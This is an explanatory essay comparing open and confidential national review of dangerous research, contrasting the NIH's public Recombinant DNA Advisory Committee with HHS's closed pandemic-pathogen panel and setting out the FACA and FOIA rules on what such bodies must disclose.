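# Public versus confidential deliberation in national review of dangerous research

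## What a national review body decides, and what it can make public

Some research could harm people far outside the laboratory, and governments have been reluctant to let scientists alone decide whether it goes ahead. A national review body is a government committee or agency that judges whether a particular piece of dangerous research may receive funds, proceed, or be made public. The United States has had such bodies since the 1970s. One debated its cases in public, while another met in private and kept even its members' names secret.

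Genetic engineering was the first field to be reviewed this way. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, held public debates on experiments that splice genes from one organism into another, and later debated gene therapy trials in patients the same way.

Enhanced pathogens came next. These are germs that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, often to learn how a natural strain might start a pandemic. The *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines a "potential pandemic pathogen" as one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. It becomes "enhanced" when someone has raised its transmissibility or virulence. Germs that circulate in nature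 do not count. In July 2026 the government moved to a wider category, dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment, a changed host range and the recreation of an extinct agent. Work on a biological agent that has one of these outcomes falls into the category if serious harm to society could follow. Federal agencies may not fund such research. Only "potential" cases go to review, where a single independent third-party review body (ITPRB) checks that the project will not meet the definition.

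The newest candidates for national review are frontier models, AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models the order covers. Developers may then volunteer a new model for a 30-day government examination before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

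### Advising, recommending on funding, licensing

These bodies differ in the effect of their judgments, and some only advise. By 2014 the RAC had no formal regulatory role, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014). Its opinions went to NIH, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the ethics and safety boards of the institutions running the trials, and the recipients decided what to do with them.

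A second power is to recommend whether a project should be funded. In the confidential HHS review of enhanced pathogens that began in 2017, known as P3CO review, the panel could find a project acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable if the researchers modified certain experiments or added safeguards. The funding agency then made the decision. The ITPRB will also send its recommendations to funders. Its role carries some force because an agency may not fund a potential gain-of-function project until the panel has reviewed it. The panel has no such leverage over work without federal funding, and the policy's drafters concede that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation.

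A licensing body can forbid research regardless of who funds it. The FDA has that power over gene therapy trials, but no federal body has it over frontier AI models. The Congressional Research Service describes the 2026 order as stopping short of licensing or compulsory clearance. Conditions on federal grants would also do little to restrict frontier models, since private companies build most of them with private money.

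Secrecy weakens a committee that can only advise more than it weakens a licensing agency. The committee depends on people hearing its advice, whereas the agency can refuse a license in private and still enforce its decision.

### Nine items, each open or closed

Any review has at least nine parts, and the government can publish or withhold each of them separately, though people tend to describe the whole review as either public or secret.

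1. The charter and criteria: what the body is for and what tests it applies. HHS published the eight tests for its 2017 pathogen reviews, one of which was that no equally effective and less risky method exist. The benchmark for frontier AI models is classified.
2. The membership: who sits on the body and what interests they have. The 2026 pathogen policy instructs the ITPRB to provide its members' names and to confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.
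3. The list of pending cases. Without it, outsiders cannot tell a body that approves everything from a body that hardly sees anything.
4. The application: the researchers' proposal, with their risk assessment and safety plan. Applicants to the RAC could strike out proprietary details before the committee read the papers.
5. The discussion: what members said to each other, heard live or read later in minutes. NIH kept a database in which a search for, say, arthritis would turn up the relevant gene therapy trials and the minutes of the RAC's debates about them.
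6. The vote: the result and, if the body chooses, how each member voted.
7. The reasons: how the body applied its criteria to the case.
8. The conditions: changes to the experiments, extra safeguards, limits on publication.
9. The follow-up: whether the researchers kept to the conditions and what went wrong. Under the 2026 policy a committee at the researchers' own institution checks the safety plan at least once a year, and funding agencies send annual reports to White House offices. The ITPRB's yearly public report has to cover only its recommendations.

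A single review body can publish some parts of its work and withhold others. HHS published the criteria for P3CO review but kept the members' identities secret. *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says that two influenza projects were approved because no feasible alternative was equally effective and less risky. It also mentions that the awards were conditional on changes, but does not list them. ASPR does not release proposals that HHS turned down, on the ground that the work was never funded.

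Process transparency means showing how a body reached its decision, including who said what. This requires publishing the discussion and the vote, and in practice the application too, since readers cannot follow an argument about a document they have not seen. Outcome transparency means publishing the decision, its reasons and its conditions while keeping the discussion private. It can include the result of the vote, but not how each member voted. The charter, the membership and the list of pending cases matter for both, because outsiders can learn from them that a review is happening, who is doing it and by what standard. Follow-up is the easiest item to forget, but unless it is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory met the conditions.

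### What US law opens by default

When an agency sets up a review body, the main statute that applies is the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. Congress passed it because panels advising the government had multiplied, and a Senate committee feared that private interests could use them to influence officials out of public view. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the Act in the 2023 fiscal year, 264 of them at HHS.

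The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers any panel that the President or an agency establishes or uses for advice, if at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. Under the Act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), such a panel must file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings, open them to the public and accept written statements from anyone interested. It must also keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded. The public can inspect the papers that members work from, within the limits of freedom of information law. Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, the panel only advises and an official makes the decision.

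Under FACA, the head of the agency may close all or part of a meeting but must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The U.S. Code lists ten permitted grounds for closure, which come from the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. The grounds most likely to matter for dangerous research cover properly classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, personal privacy, and disclosures that would seriously frustrate a planned agency action.

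These grounds can close an entire meeting, whether or not the research under review is dangerous. Stuessy and Marchsteiner reproduce a notice in which NIH closed meetings on grant applications because the discussion could reveal trade secrets, patentable material and personal details about the applicants. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the Act also generally does not cover a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, so a panel with open plenary meetings can do its detailed review privately in subcommittee.

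The larger exception is for panels made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials, to which FACA does not apply. The Act does not require the agency to file a charter for such a panel, announce its meetings, keep minutes or give a written reason for closing a meeting. HHS has had both types of panel in the same field. Its National Biodefense Science Board has 13 voting members from outside the government, and ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* tells applicants to expect at least two public meetings a year. The P3CO panel consisted of federal officials and held no public meetings.

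An agency cannot avoid FACA by hiring outsiders temporarily, because the exception covers only permanent staff. The biodefence board's members serve as "special government employees", a status for people who do temporary work for the government on no more than 130 days a year. A panel with even one member of this kind, such as a university virologist, would fall under FACA.

It is unclear whether FACA covers the ITPRB. The 2026 policy calls for "officials and subject matter experts" but doesn't specify whether the experts must be federal employees. If some are not, FACA would seem to apply. However, ASPR has announced that a federally funded research and development centre, an outside organisation that does long-term contract work for the government, will administer the panel to protect its independence. FACA covers only panels that an agency establishes or uses, so lawyers could dispute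 whether the contractor's role puts this one outside the Act.

For panels of officials, what remains is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. It works only on request, and it has nine exemptions, which the Department of Commerce's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions* sets out. Commerce houses the federal centre that tests frontier AI models, so its reading of them matters here. Three exemptions do most of the work in reviews of dangerous research:

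- classified information on national defence or foreign policy;
- trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential, where the legal test for "confidential" is itself in dispute;
- privileged communications within or between agencies, including the "deliberative process" privilege, which protects officials' debate before a decision.

The other six cover internal personnel rules, information that another statute protects, personal privacy, law enforcement records, bank supervision, and well data.

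An exemption under the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to withhold a record but rarely requires it to. The Department of Commerce tells its staff that they may release exempt material if they foresee no harm and no other law forbids it. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, a standard the Department of Justice had already adopted. The deliberative process privilege expires when a record is 25 years old, according to the Defense Health Agency's *FOIA Exemptions*. Agencies cannot use the exemptions to keep records from Congress, although executive privilege may still apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. Legislators may therefore be able to see records of a review that is closed to the public.

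FOIA lets agencies withhold records to protect frank discussion, but none of the ten grounds for closing a meeting protects frankness in general. *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, identifies only two grounds that protect deliberation. One applies where disclosure would do financial damage or frustrate a planned action, and the other covers litigation and formal rulings on individual cases. An agency therefore settles much of the question of openness when it chooses a panel's members. If the panel includes an outside scientist, a wish for candour is not enough to close the meeting, but if only officials take part, candour is a standard reason for withholding the record.

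Both sets of exceptions also fit information hazards poorly. These are risks that arise from spreading true information, such as a method that someone could misuse. Neither set covers a dangerous method that is unclassified, has no commercial value to its owner, and falls under no other secrecy statute. To keep such a method secret, an agency has to classify it or stretch another exception to cover it.

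The table sets the nine items against these defaults.

| Item | Panel with outside members (FACA) | Panel of federal officials only |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and criteria | Agency files the charter with Congress; no separate duty to publish criteria | Agency's choice |
| Membership | Minutes name those present | Agency's choice |
| Pending cases | Public notice of meetings; agenda open to inspection | Agency's choice |
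| Application | Open to inspection, minus FOIA exemptions | On request, minus FOIA exemptions |
| Discussion | Open, unless the agency head closes it in writing | Usually exempt as deliberative |
| Vote | Minutes give conclusions, not necessarily individual votes | Usually exempt as deliberative |
| Reasons | Committee's reasons in its minutes and reports; the deciding official's reasons are the agency's choice | Agency's choice |
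| Conditions | Agency's choice, or on request under FOIA | Agency's choice, or on request under FOIA |
| Follow-up | Agency's choice, or on request under FOIA | Agency's choice, or on request under FOIA |

The two columns converge towards the bottom. FACA governs the committee and has less force once the committee has given its advice to an official. The law covers transparency of process, so an agency could obey it fully without ever telling the public what it decided or on what terms.

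Congress requires more of agencies headed by a group of Senate-confirmed presidential appointees, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. The Sunshine Act applies to these agencies in full. When one votes to close a meeting, it has to publish a written explanation and a list of expected attendees within a day. It also has to keep a transcript or recording (for some meetings, full minutes will do) and release whatever parts the ten grounds for closure do not cover.

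### Four positions

Most of the disagreement over these defaults concerns the application, the discussion and the reasons. Supporters of open meetings want the body to debate each case in meetings anyone can attend, as the RAC did, and to close them only for specific details. Supporters of confidential review want to keep members' identities and discussions private, as in P3CO review, so that reviewers can speak freely and dangerous details do not spread. A middle position is to close the meetings but require the body to publish its decisions, reasons and conditions. The remaining position is to let vetted outsiders, independent of both the developer and the reviewing agency, see the confidential material and publish limited reports on it.

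## The case for open meetings: the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Supporters of open deliberation point to the RAC, which met in public, with few exceptions, for more than forty years. They argue that gene splicing and gene therapy won acceptance partly because anyone could watch scientists, ethicists and lay members debate the experiments. NIH ended the committee's reviews in 2019, saying they duplicated the work of the FDA, the drug regulator.

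### A committee that scientists asked for

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and some feared that they might create new pathogens or spread cancer. After a conference in 1973, participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the danger. The academy formed a seven-member committee, which met once, in April 1974. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Introduction* (2014) to its review of the RAC, the members then asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and experiments that would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also urged NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards, work out how to contain them and write guidelines.

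NIH set up the RAC on October 7, 1974. At first it appointed only experts in recombinant DNA techniques, but it soon added scientists from other fields and then lay members. The first lay member was a professor of government, and the second was a professor of ethics who later chaired the committee. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, proposed that nonscientists fill a third of the seats. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) lists ethicists, theologians and university presidents among the nonscientists. By the mid-1990s the RAC had 14 scientists and nine public representatives, according to Brown's *Zooming Through Review*.

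The committee's first large task was to draft safety guidelines, which NIH published in 1976. They covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for such work, including privately funded projects. NIH enforced them through its grants. In 1980 it emerged that an American researcher had tried gene transfer on patients in Italy and Israel to avoid the RAC, and NIH barred the researcher from funding.

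Gene therapy raised questions that laboratory safety rules did not answer, and in 1984 NIH created a Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee under the ethicist LeRoy Walters. The following year the subcommittee drafted the "Points to Consider", more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for anyone planning a trial. No one had yet submitted a protocol, the detailed plan of a trial, so the subcommittee cancelled meetings and reviewed a "practice protocol" to learn the job. Researchers could read the questions years before the subcommittee received its first real protocol.

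### From notice to minutes

By 1990 the procedure was well established. NIH announced each meeting at least 30 days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the committee could not vote on an item missing from the notice. Researchers submitted their protocol, and the subcommittee reviewed it in an open meeting before making a recommendation to the full RAC.

At the full meeting the chair called on speakers in a fixed order. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) for March 30 record the order as set out by Gerard McGarrity, then the chair. Members assigned to review the case spoke first, followed by other members, consultants and NIH staff. Members of the public came next, with priority for those who had sent written comments. The committee then voted, often attaching conditions, and the NIH director gave the formal approval. Members corrected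 and approved the minutes at their next meeting. In July 1990 McGarrity asked staff to replace the phrase "passed by majority vote" in an earlier set of minutes with the actual count.

NIH later opened the process further. It put protocols due for public review on its website, gave copies to anyone who asked, and placed the committee's correspondence with researchers on the public record. Members sent researchers written questions before the meeting, and the researchers had to answer in writing. Anyone could watch a webcast of the discussion and read the transcript afterwards.

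### The ADA trial

The first gene therapy trial that the RAC approved was for children who lack a working gene for the enzyme adenosine deaminase, or ADA. Without the enzyme, a toxic substance builds up and the immune system fails. W. French Anderson and R. Michael Blaese of the NIH proposed to take white blood cells from a child, insert a working copy of the gene, and return the cells to the child's blood. Doctors could already treat the disease with injections of PEG-ADA, a form of the enzyme. About a third of patients responded well, a third partly and a third not at all.

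The full committee first heard the case on March 30, 1990. Robertson Parkman, a member of the subcommittee, pointed out that the treatment might work in two ways. The altered cells could supply extra enzyme, or they could live longer and fight infections themselves. Parkman asked which explanation the researchers relied on and what data they had for it. William Kelley, a RAC member, added that the protocol had no evidence on how long the cells would last in the blood. The researchers had to return with answers.

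Michael Hershfield of Duke University, who was not a member, then corrected Anderson's statement that he had reviewed the protocol for one of NIH's own ethics boards. Hershfield told the meeting that the board had asked him for a review several weeks earlier but that the protocol had never arrived.

On June 1 the subcommittee gave tentative approval with eight conditions. The researchers had to warn parents more strongly about the risk of cancer and stop the trial if the therapy caused two deaths. They could not infuse cells into the abdomen without further approval. They also had to state which patients they would accept, plan how to monitor them, and provide the full data from related experiments in Milan.

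Those data came to the subcommittee on July 30. Claudio Bordignon, the Milan researcher, had put cells from a child with ADA deficiency into mice that lacked working immune systems. Cells without the gene did not survive, but cells with it lasted about as long as cells from a healthy person. The next day Martin Gellert, the RAC member who presented the case, pointed out two weaknesses. The child had been taking PEG-ADA and was too well to qualify for the American trial, and the Milan group had used a different vector (the altered virus that carries the gene into the cell). The experiment supported the idea that treated cells live longer, but it could not show whether they would help the rest of the immune system by removing the toxin.

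The RAC approved the trial by 16 votes to 1 on the morning of July 31, 1990, according to the *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990). The Institute of Medicine dates the approval to 1989, but the minutes contradict this. Reporters from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the Associated Press and ABC News attended. Although the meeting was open, the minutes do not name the member who voted no or give that member's reasons.

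Follow-up was also public. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (1990) record that on October 16 Anderson told the committee that a four-year-old girl had received her first infusion on September 14 and her second the day before the meeting, with no apparent side effects. An interim report was on the agenda again the following February.

Because the meetings were open, Hershfield was in the room to correct Anderson, and researchers elsewhere could read which evidence had satisfied the committee and how weak some of it was. A closed panel with the same members could still have demanded the stopping rule, the cancer warning and the Milan data.

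### What its defenders say openness achieved

NIH's first argument for the committee's openness is public acceptance. NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* describes "transparency and access" as the committee's defining characteristics and says they made it possible for the public to accept an important technology. Anderson made a similar argument at the March 1990 meeting, saying the committee existed to give the public confidence that the research was sound, ethical and no threat to health. In the 1970s and early 1980s, members of Congress proposed replacing the guidelines with regulations and creating a national commission that would have reduced the role of NIH and scientific experts, but Congress passed none of these bills. The Institute of Medicine cites observers who think early special review may have shielded researchers from swings in public opinion.

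It is plausible that the committee's open meetings calmed the public, but this is hard to prove. Scientists also came to understand the risks better over the same years, which would have calmed people even if the committee had met in private.

Second, open meetings let laboratories learn from each other's reviews. In 1990 few local ethics and safety boards knew much about gene therapy. McGarrity observed that the local experts were usually the people submitting the protocol. The first proposal from outside NIH came that summer from St. Jude's hospital, whose ethics board had been unsure how to judge it. The researchers submitted it unfinished, partly to see how the national committee would respond. The subcommittee deferred it and asked for laboratory data.

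Some evidence suggests that the reviews improved trials. The Institute of Medicine describes a study by Scharschmidt and Lo of 53 public reviews between December 2000 and June 2004. Members most often raised concerns about which patients researchers would enrol, particularly the need to exclude those at higher risk of harm, and next most often about how researchers would increase the dose. The study did not rate how serious the concerns were or check whether trials of other new treatments had as many flaws, so it cannot show how much harm the reviews prevented.

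Defenders also valued the RAC as a place for ethical questions that other reviewers did not ask. On July 31, 1990, the committee considered a second trial, which would give cancer patients white blood cells carrying the gene for tumor necrosis factor, a protein that can shrink tumors but is highly toxic. Charles Epstein, a member, objected that the consent form used the word "treatments" although the trial was meant to find the highest dose that patients could tolerate. A patient without scientific training would sign it expecting treatment for cancer. During the coffee break, the lead researcher, Steven Rosenberg, worked on new wording with Epstein and two others, and the committee then approved the trial 17 to 0.

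Local ethics boards also check consent forms, so the RAC's review in this example was more careful but not unique. Unlike these boards and the FDA, the RAC could discuss effects on society. Federal rules tell ethics boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks, and the FDA concentrates on safety and efficacy. Under its guidelines, the RAC refused to consider trials that would alter inherited DNA or transfer genes to a fetus.

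### From approving to advising

The number of gene therapy protocols grew quickly in the early 1990s, and many resembled trials the RAC had already discussed. Researchers complained about how long reviews took. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would be mainly responsible for reviewing protocols, while the RAC would publicly discuss only novel ones. An outside committee under the geneticist Inder Verma endorsed the RAC's narrower role but concluded that gene transfer still deserved public scrutiny. Brown quoted Barrie Carter, a research director at a gene therapy company, who was glad to see the end of "silly case-by-case review".

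In 1996 NIH went further and proposed to abolish the committee. After public resistance, it kept the RAC but ended its role in approving individual trials. Researchers with NIH support still had to submit their protocols. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a trial that the RAC had reviewed without knowing that it was breaking the rules. Support for the committee revived after his death and a dispute over unreported side effects.

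The share of protocols the committee chose for public discussion fell from 100 per cent in 1992 to 37 per cent in 2002 and 20 per cent in 2012.

### The 2014 review

NIH then asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC should continue reviewing individual trials. The institute appointed 11 experts under Larry Gostin. The experts heard from gene therapy researchers, investors, regulators and patient groups in open session, according to the institute's *Data Sources and Methods* (2014).

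They praised the RAC's record, concluding that it had won public trust and helped to make trials safe. But they found that its review of individual protocols no longer offered unique benefits except in special circumstances, and that regulation without a benefit should go. Under their proposal a protocol would go to public review only if other regulators could not review it adequately and it also met at least one of three criteria:

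- it uses a vector, genetic material or delivery method that no one has tried in humans before;
- its safety data come from a new type of preclinical test, such as a new animal model, whose value no one has confirmed;
- its vector, gene or delivery method may have toxic effects that are not widely known, so that other regulators would struggle to evaluate it.

The NIH director could also choose a trial for review if it raised significant social or ethical concerns. The Institute of Medicine wanted the director to choose, after consulting other regulators, because a committee that picks its own cases could prolong its own existence indefinitely.

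The experts tried the criteria on three protocols that the RAC had recently chosen to discuss. The first, which would deliver a gene to the brain and spinal cord of children with a fatal nerve disease, would still qualify because no one had tested the gene or the route before. The second, a brain cancer trial, might qualify because giving its virus intravenously could have toxic effects that few people knew about. The third, which would use a modified virus against head and neck cancer, would not qualify. The RAC had picked it partly because the product was new to the United States, but researchers had already tested the gene, the vector and the route elsewhere.

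The experts wanted the remaining reviews to stay open. They also advised NIH to consider whether other emerging technologies needed a similar public forum, with the RAC as one possible model.

NIH adopted similar criteria in 2016, after which the RAC reviewed only about 1 per cent of protocols, according to the 2014 committee's chair. NIH ended the reviews in April 2019. It explained in its notice that researchers were submitting the same protocols, amendments, annual reports and reports of serious side effects to two agencies, which no other area of clinical research required.

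### What openness cost and what made the RAC redundant

The researchers complained mainly about delay, but meeting in public caused only a small part of it. Rosenberg told the March 1990 meeting that it would be unconscionable to hold up treatments for deadly diseases by five or six months. The RAC met three times a year, while the FDA and the local boards met monthly. If the subcommittee approved a trial on June 1, the researchers would have to wait until October 16 for the full committee. Members cut the wait to two months by adding a July meeting. The notice requirement did add delay, since arranging a meeting took about 45 days in practice. But NIH also gives notice of its advisory panels' closed meetings, so closing the RAC's meetings would not have saved that time.

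Openness had other drawbacks. The Institute of Medicine reports that approval of the first gene transfer study, in 1988, was delayed because the investigators hesitated to hand over safety data, fearing it would hurt their chances of publishing. Kelley said it was also hard to hold a complete scientific discussion in front of the press, and that the investigators' presence could be just as inhibiting. Richard Mulligan, another member, admitted to holding back on technical points because other members and the public might not see their relevance. Kelley suggested a private "executive session", but Walters defended fully open meetings, arguing that the public might otherwise think there was something to hide. The members settled on written reviews and replies before each meeting, so that much of the technical argument could take place on paper.

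The RAC came to duplicate the FDA's work because the FDA's role grew. The FDA had little part in this field in 1974, but it claimed authority over gene therapy in the mid-1980s, built up a specialist staff, and by 1993 had reviewed hundreds of proposals for cell and gene therapy. It asked for more detail than the RAC on manufacturing and toxicity, and by the late 1990s it could stop a trial while the RAC could not. Because the two bodies reviewed many of the same safety questions, the RAC would have been just as redundant if it had met in private.

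The FDA did not duplicate the public discussion, because by law it keeps its reviews of experimental gene therapies confidential until it licenses a product. The Institute of Medicine found that no other body in the system reviewed protocols in public. The overlap was therefore a good reason to stop reviewing routine trials twice, but a weaker reason to stop discussing the few novel ones in public.

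Besides ending the discussions, NIH (2019) stated that it would no longer register new gene transfer trials or accept annual and safety reports on existing ones. Its public database of more than 1,000 trials and their side effects had depended on that registration. Many trials still appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's general register, but the FDA does not publish its reviews while a trial is under way.

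### Was the job done?

James Wilson, a gene therapy researcher who had attended RAC meetings since the late 1980s, welcomed the decision. In *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*, he called federal oversight essential to the field's development but thought this was the right time for the committee to step down. Its overlap with the FDA had become a growing problem as gene therapy moved into the pharmaceutical industry. Its deliberations had also often become "theatrical", a word quoted in Medical Xpress' *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee a good thing* (2018). Wilson knew the system's failures at first hand because he had headed the trial in which Gelsinger died, as Dimond recounts. He also belonged to the profession that the committee reviewed, but others without a trial at stake agreed with him. One public comment to NIH (2018) came from someone who had chaired biosafety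 committees for more than 300 institutions and thought the field had advanced far enough for the committee to step down.

Cargill (2026) objects that the 2019 amendments removed three national mechanisms, for guidance, monitoring and review, with worrying consequences for the ethical oversight of new biotechnologies. Cargill's test case is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. NIH had renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and asked it to consider emerging technologies broadly instead of reviewing trials. Cargill argues that the new committee never took up xenotransplantation, although it met the committee's criteria, and that local boards lost a source of expert help.

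The chair of the 2014 committee has replied that gene therapy is no longer novel and that the FDA and local boards now have the main responsibility for it. The chair says NExTRAC listed xenotransplantation as a possible topic at its first meeting, but met only about twice a year and had too little money to cover every topic that qualified. The chair nevertheless accepts much of Cargill's case, agreeing that local boards have limited capacity for ethical questions, that the FDA has no power to weigh concerns about values, and that a standing national review would relieve the boards.

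They differ mainly over whether NExTRAC failed or lacked the means to do more, a question that matters less now that the panel has closed. In May 2025 its members learned that the government was ending it to improve efficiency, and they met for the last time on September 29. The NIH director told them that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what those would be.

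## The case for confidential review: the US pandemic pathogen panel

While NIH was winding down the RAC's public reviews of gene therapy, HHS set up a private review for research on enhanced pathogens. In 2011 and 2012, scientists had argued over whether to publish work that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. In October 2014, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. HHS issued its framework for P3CO review in December 2017, and NIH ended the pause the same month with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

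The best defence of the closed panel is that the public debate had already taken place. According to PBS Wisconsin, deliberations during the pause included two National Academies symposiums, a 1,000-page risk-benefit analysis and an ethical analysis. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, recommended a special review for the riskiest experiments, and HHS published the criteria. The panel only had to apply them to individual proposals. HHS also committed to asking the NSABB to examine the process periodically. Outsiders could therefore debate the rules while officials decided cases in private, whereas the RAC had handled both in public.

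### From grant application to advice

Independent experts first reviewed every proposal for scientific merit. If the funding agency was still interested, it asked whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Surveillance and vaccine production did not count. Most candidates came to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in such research. There a programme officer picked out possible cases and a committee decided which ones to refer, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

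NIAID sent the proposal, with a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks, to a review group that ASPR coordinated. The group's chair chose the members and the head of ASPR confirmed them. HHS wanted the group to cover biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics, public health and several other fields, and allowed the chair to add non-voting members from other departments. The group applied eight criteria:

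1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and less risky method would answer the question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
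6. The researchers can be expected to communicate their results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets the government and the institution manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion requires a dangerous pathogen, presumably to exclude experiments that create threats unlikely to arise in nature and would therefore teach little about real pandemics.

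A proposal that failed any one criterion was unacceptable. NIAID wrote any conditions into the grant and reported its funding decision to the panel and to the White House. The panel could not impose anything itself, because the National Security Council had determined that only the funding agency has the authority to award money and attach conditions.

### Four projects

The panel reviewed four projects in its lifetime. ASPR gives the following record.

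| Referred | Project | Panel's finding | What NIAID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Released funds in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released funds in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance, a research programme | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded the other parts until March 2021 |
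| 2024 | Not disclosed | Enhanced-pathogen parts not acceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

The first two projects had passed scientific review in 2013 and were already under way when the pause began. NIAID moved the projects' money to other research within the same awards until the panel reported. GAO later compared the awards with the panel's recommendations and found that NIAID had followed them, for instance by adding reporting requirements. One of the researchers was Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who was modifying bird flu viruses to spread among ferrets. Seehafer News' *UW-Madison Scientist Allowed To Resume Controversial Flu Research* (2019) reported that Kawaoka had to notify federal officials immediately about any H5 strain that was deadly, could spread among ferrets or resisted antiviral drugs.

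Supporters of confidential review can cite this record against the worry that a private panel of HHS officials will approve whatever its colleagues at NIH want to fund. All four proposals had impressed scientific reviewers, but according to ASPR, the panel turned down the dangerous parts of two and required changes to the others.

The panel's advice on the third project is in doubt, however. According to GAO, the panel found the project acceptable with additional safeguards, and NIH funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. If so, the panel had refused nothing before 2024, and NIH was stricter than it was. The two accounts may describe the same advice, since a project can be unacceptable "as proposed" and acceptable once the researchers change it. HHS has not published the recommendation, so nobody outside the government can check.

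Four cases is also a small number compared with the 21 projects or awards that NIH had identified as having experiments that fell under the 2014 pause. Part of the difference comes from the narrower definition that HHS adopted in 2017. But the panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", a phrase in the referral criteria. One expert told the auditors that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS and CDC officials accepted that it left room for subjective judgment. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

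*NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes an experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, partly funded by NIAID, on a SARS-like virus that reached 10,000 times its initial viral load. The experiment did not go through the extra oversight, which NIH explained by saying the result had been unexpected. Publishing a list of the proposals that NIAID had considered and decided not to refer might have helped, but opening the panel's meetings would not have, since the panel never received the case.

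### How the 2019 approvals became known

HHS did not announce that it had cleared the two bird flu projects. The journal *Science* first reported this in February 2019, more than a year after the pause had ended. The *New York Times* confirmed it with federal officials, and its story, summarised in KFF's *U.S. Government Allows Controversial Research On Flu Viruses To Resume*, described outrage among scientists who opposed the research. The funding was going to the same two laboratories, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, whose work had started the H5N1 dispute.

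The newspaper asked HHS two days in a row why it had not announced the decisions, and officials did not explain, according to *Studies of deadly flu virus once banned are set to resume*, Pulse Uganda's reprint of the story. Spokeswomen for HHS and NIH said the government had already announced the end of the moratorium in December 2017. But the government had not yet approved any particular project then. NIH added that it does not usually issue news releases about new grants but lists them in RePORTER, its public database.

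Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, objected in the *Washington Post* that the government had announced neither the approval nor "the deliberations or judgments that supported it" (extract in KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion*). HHS and NIH soon publicised the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, a digest of later reporting in *Science*.

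The White House science office, OSTP, asked agencies in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) to be transparent with the public about funded projects "to the maximum extent possible". HHS based its framework on this guidance, and Inglesby and Lipsitch argued in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020) that HHS's secrecy was inconsistent with this passage.

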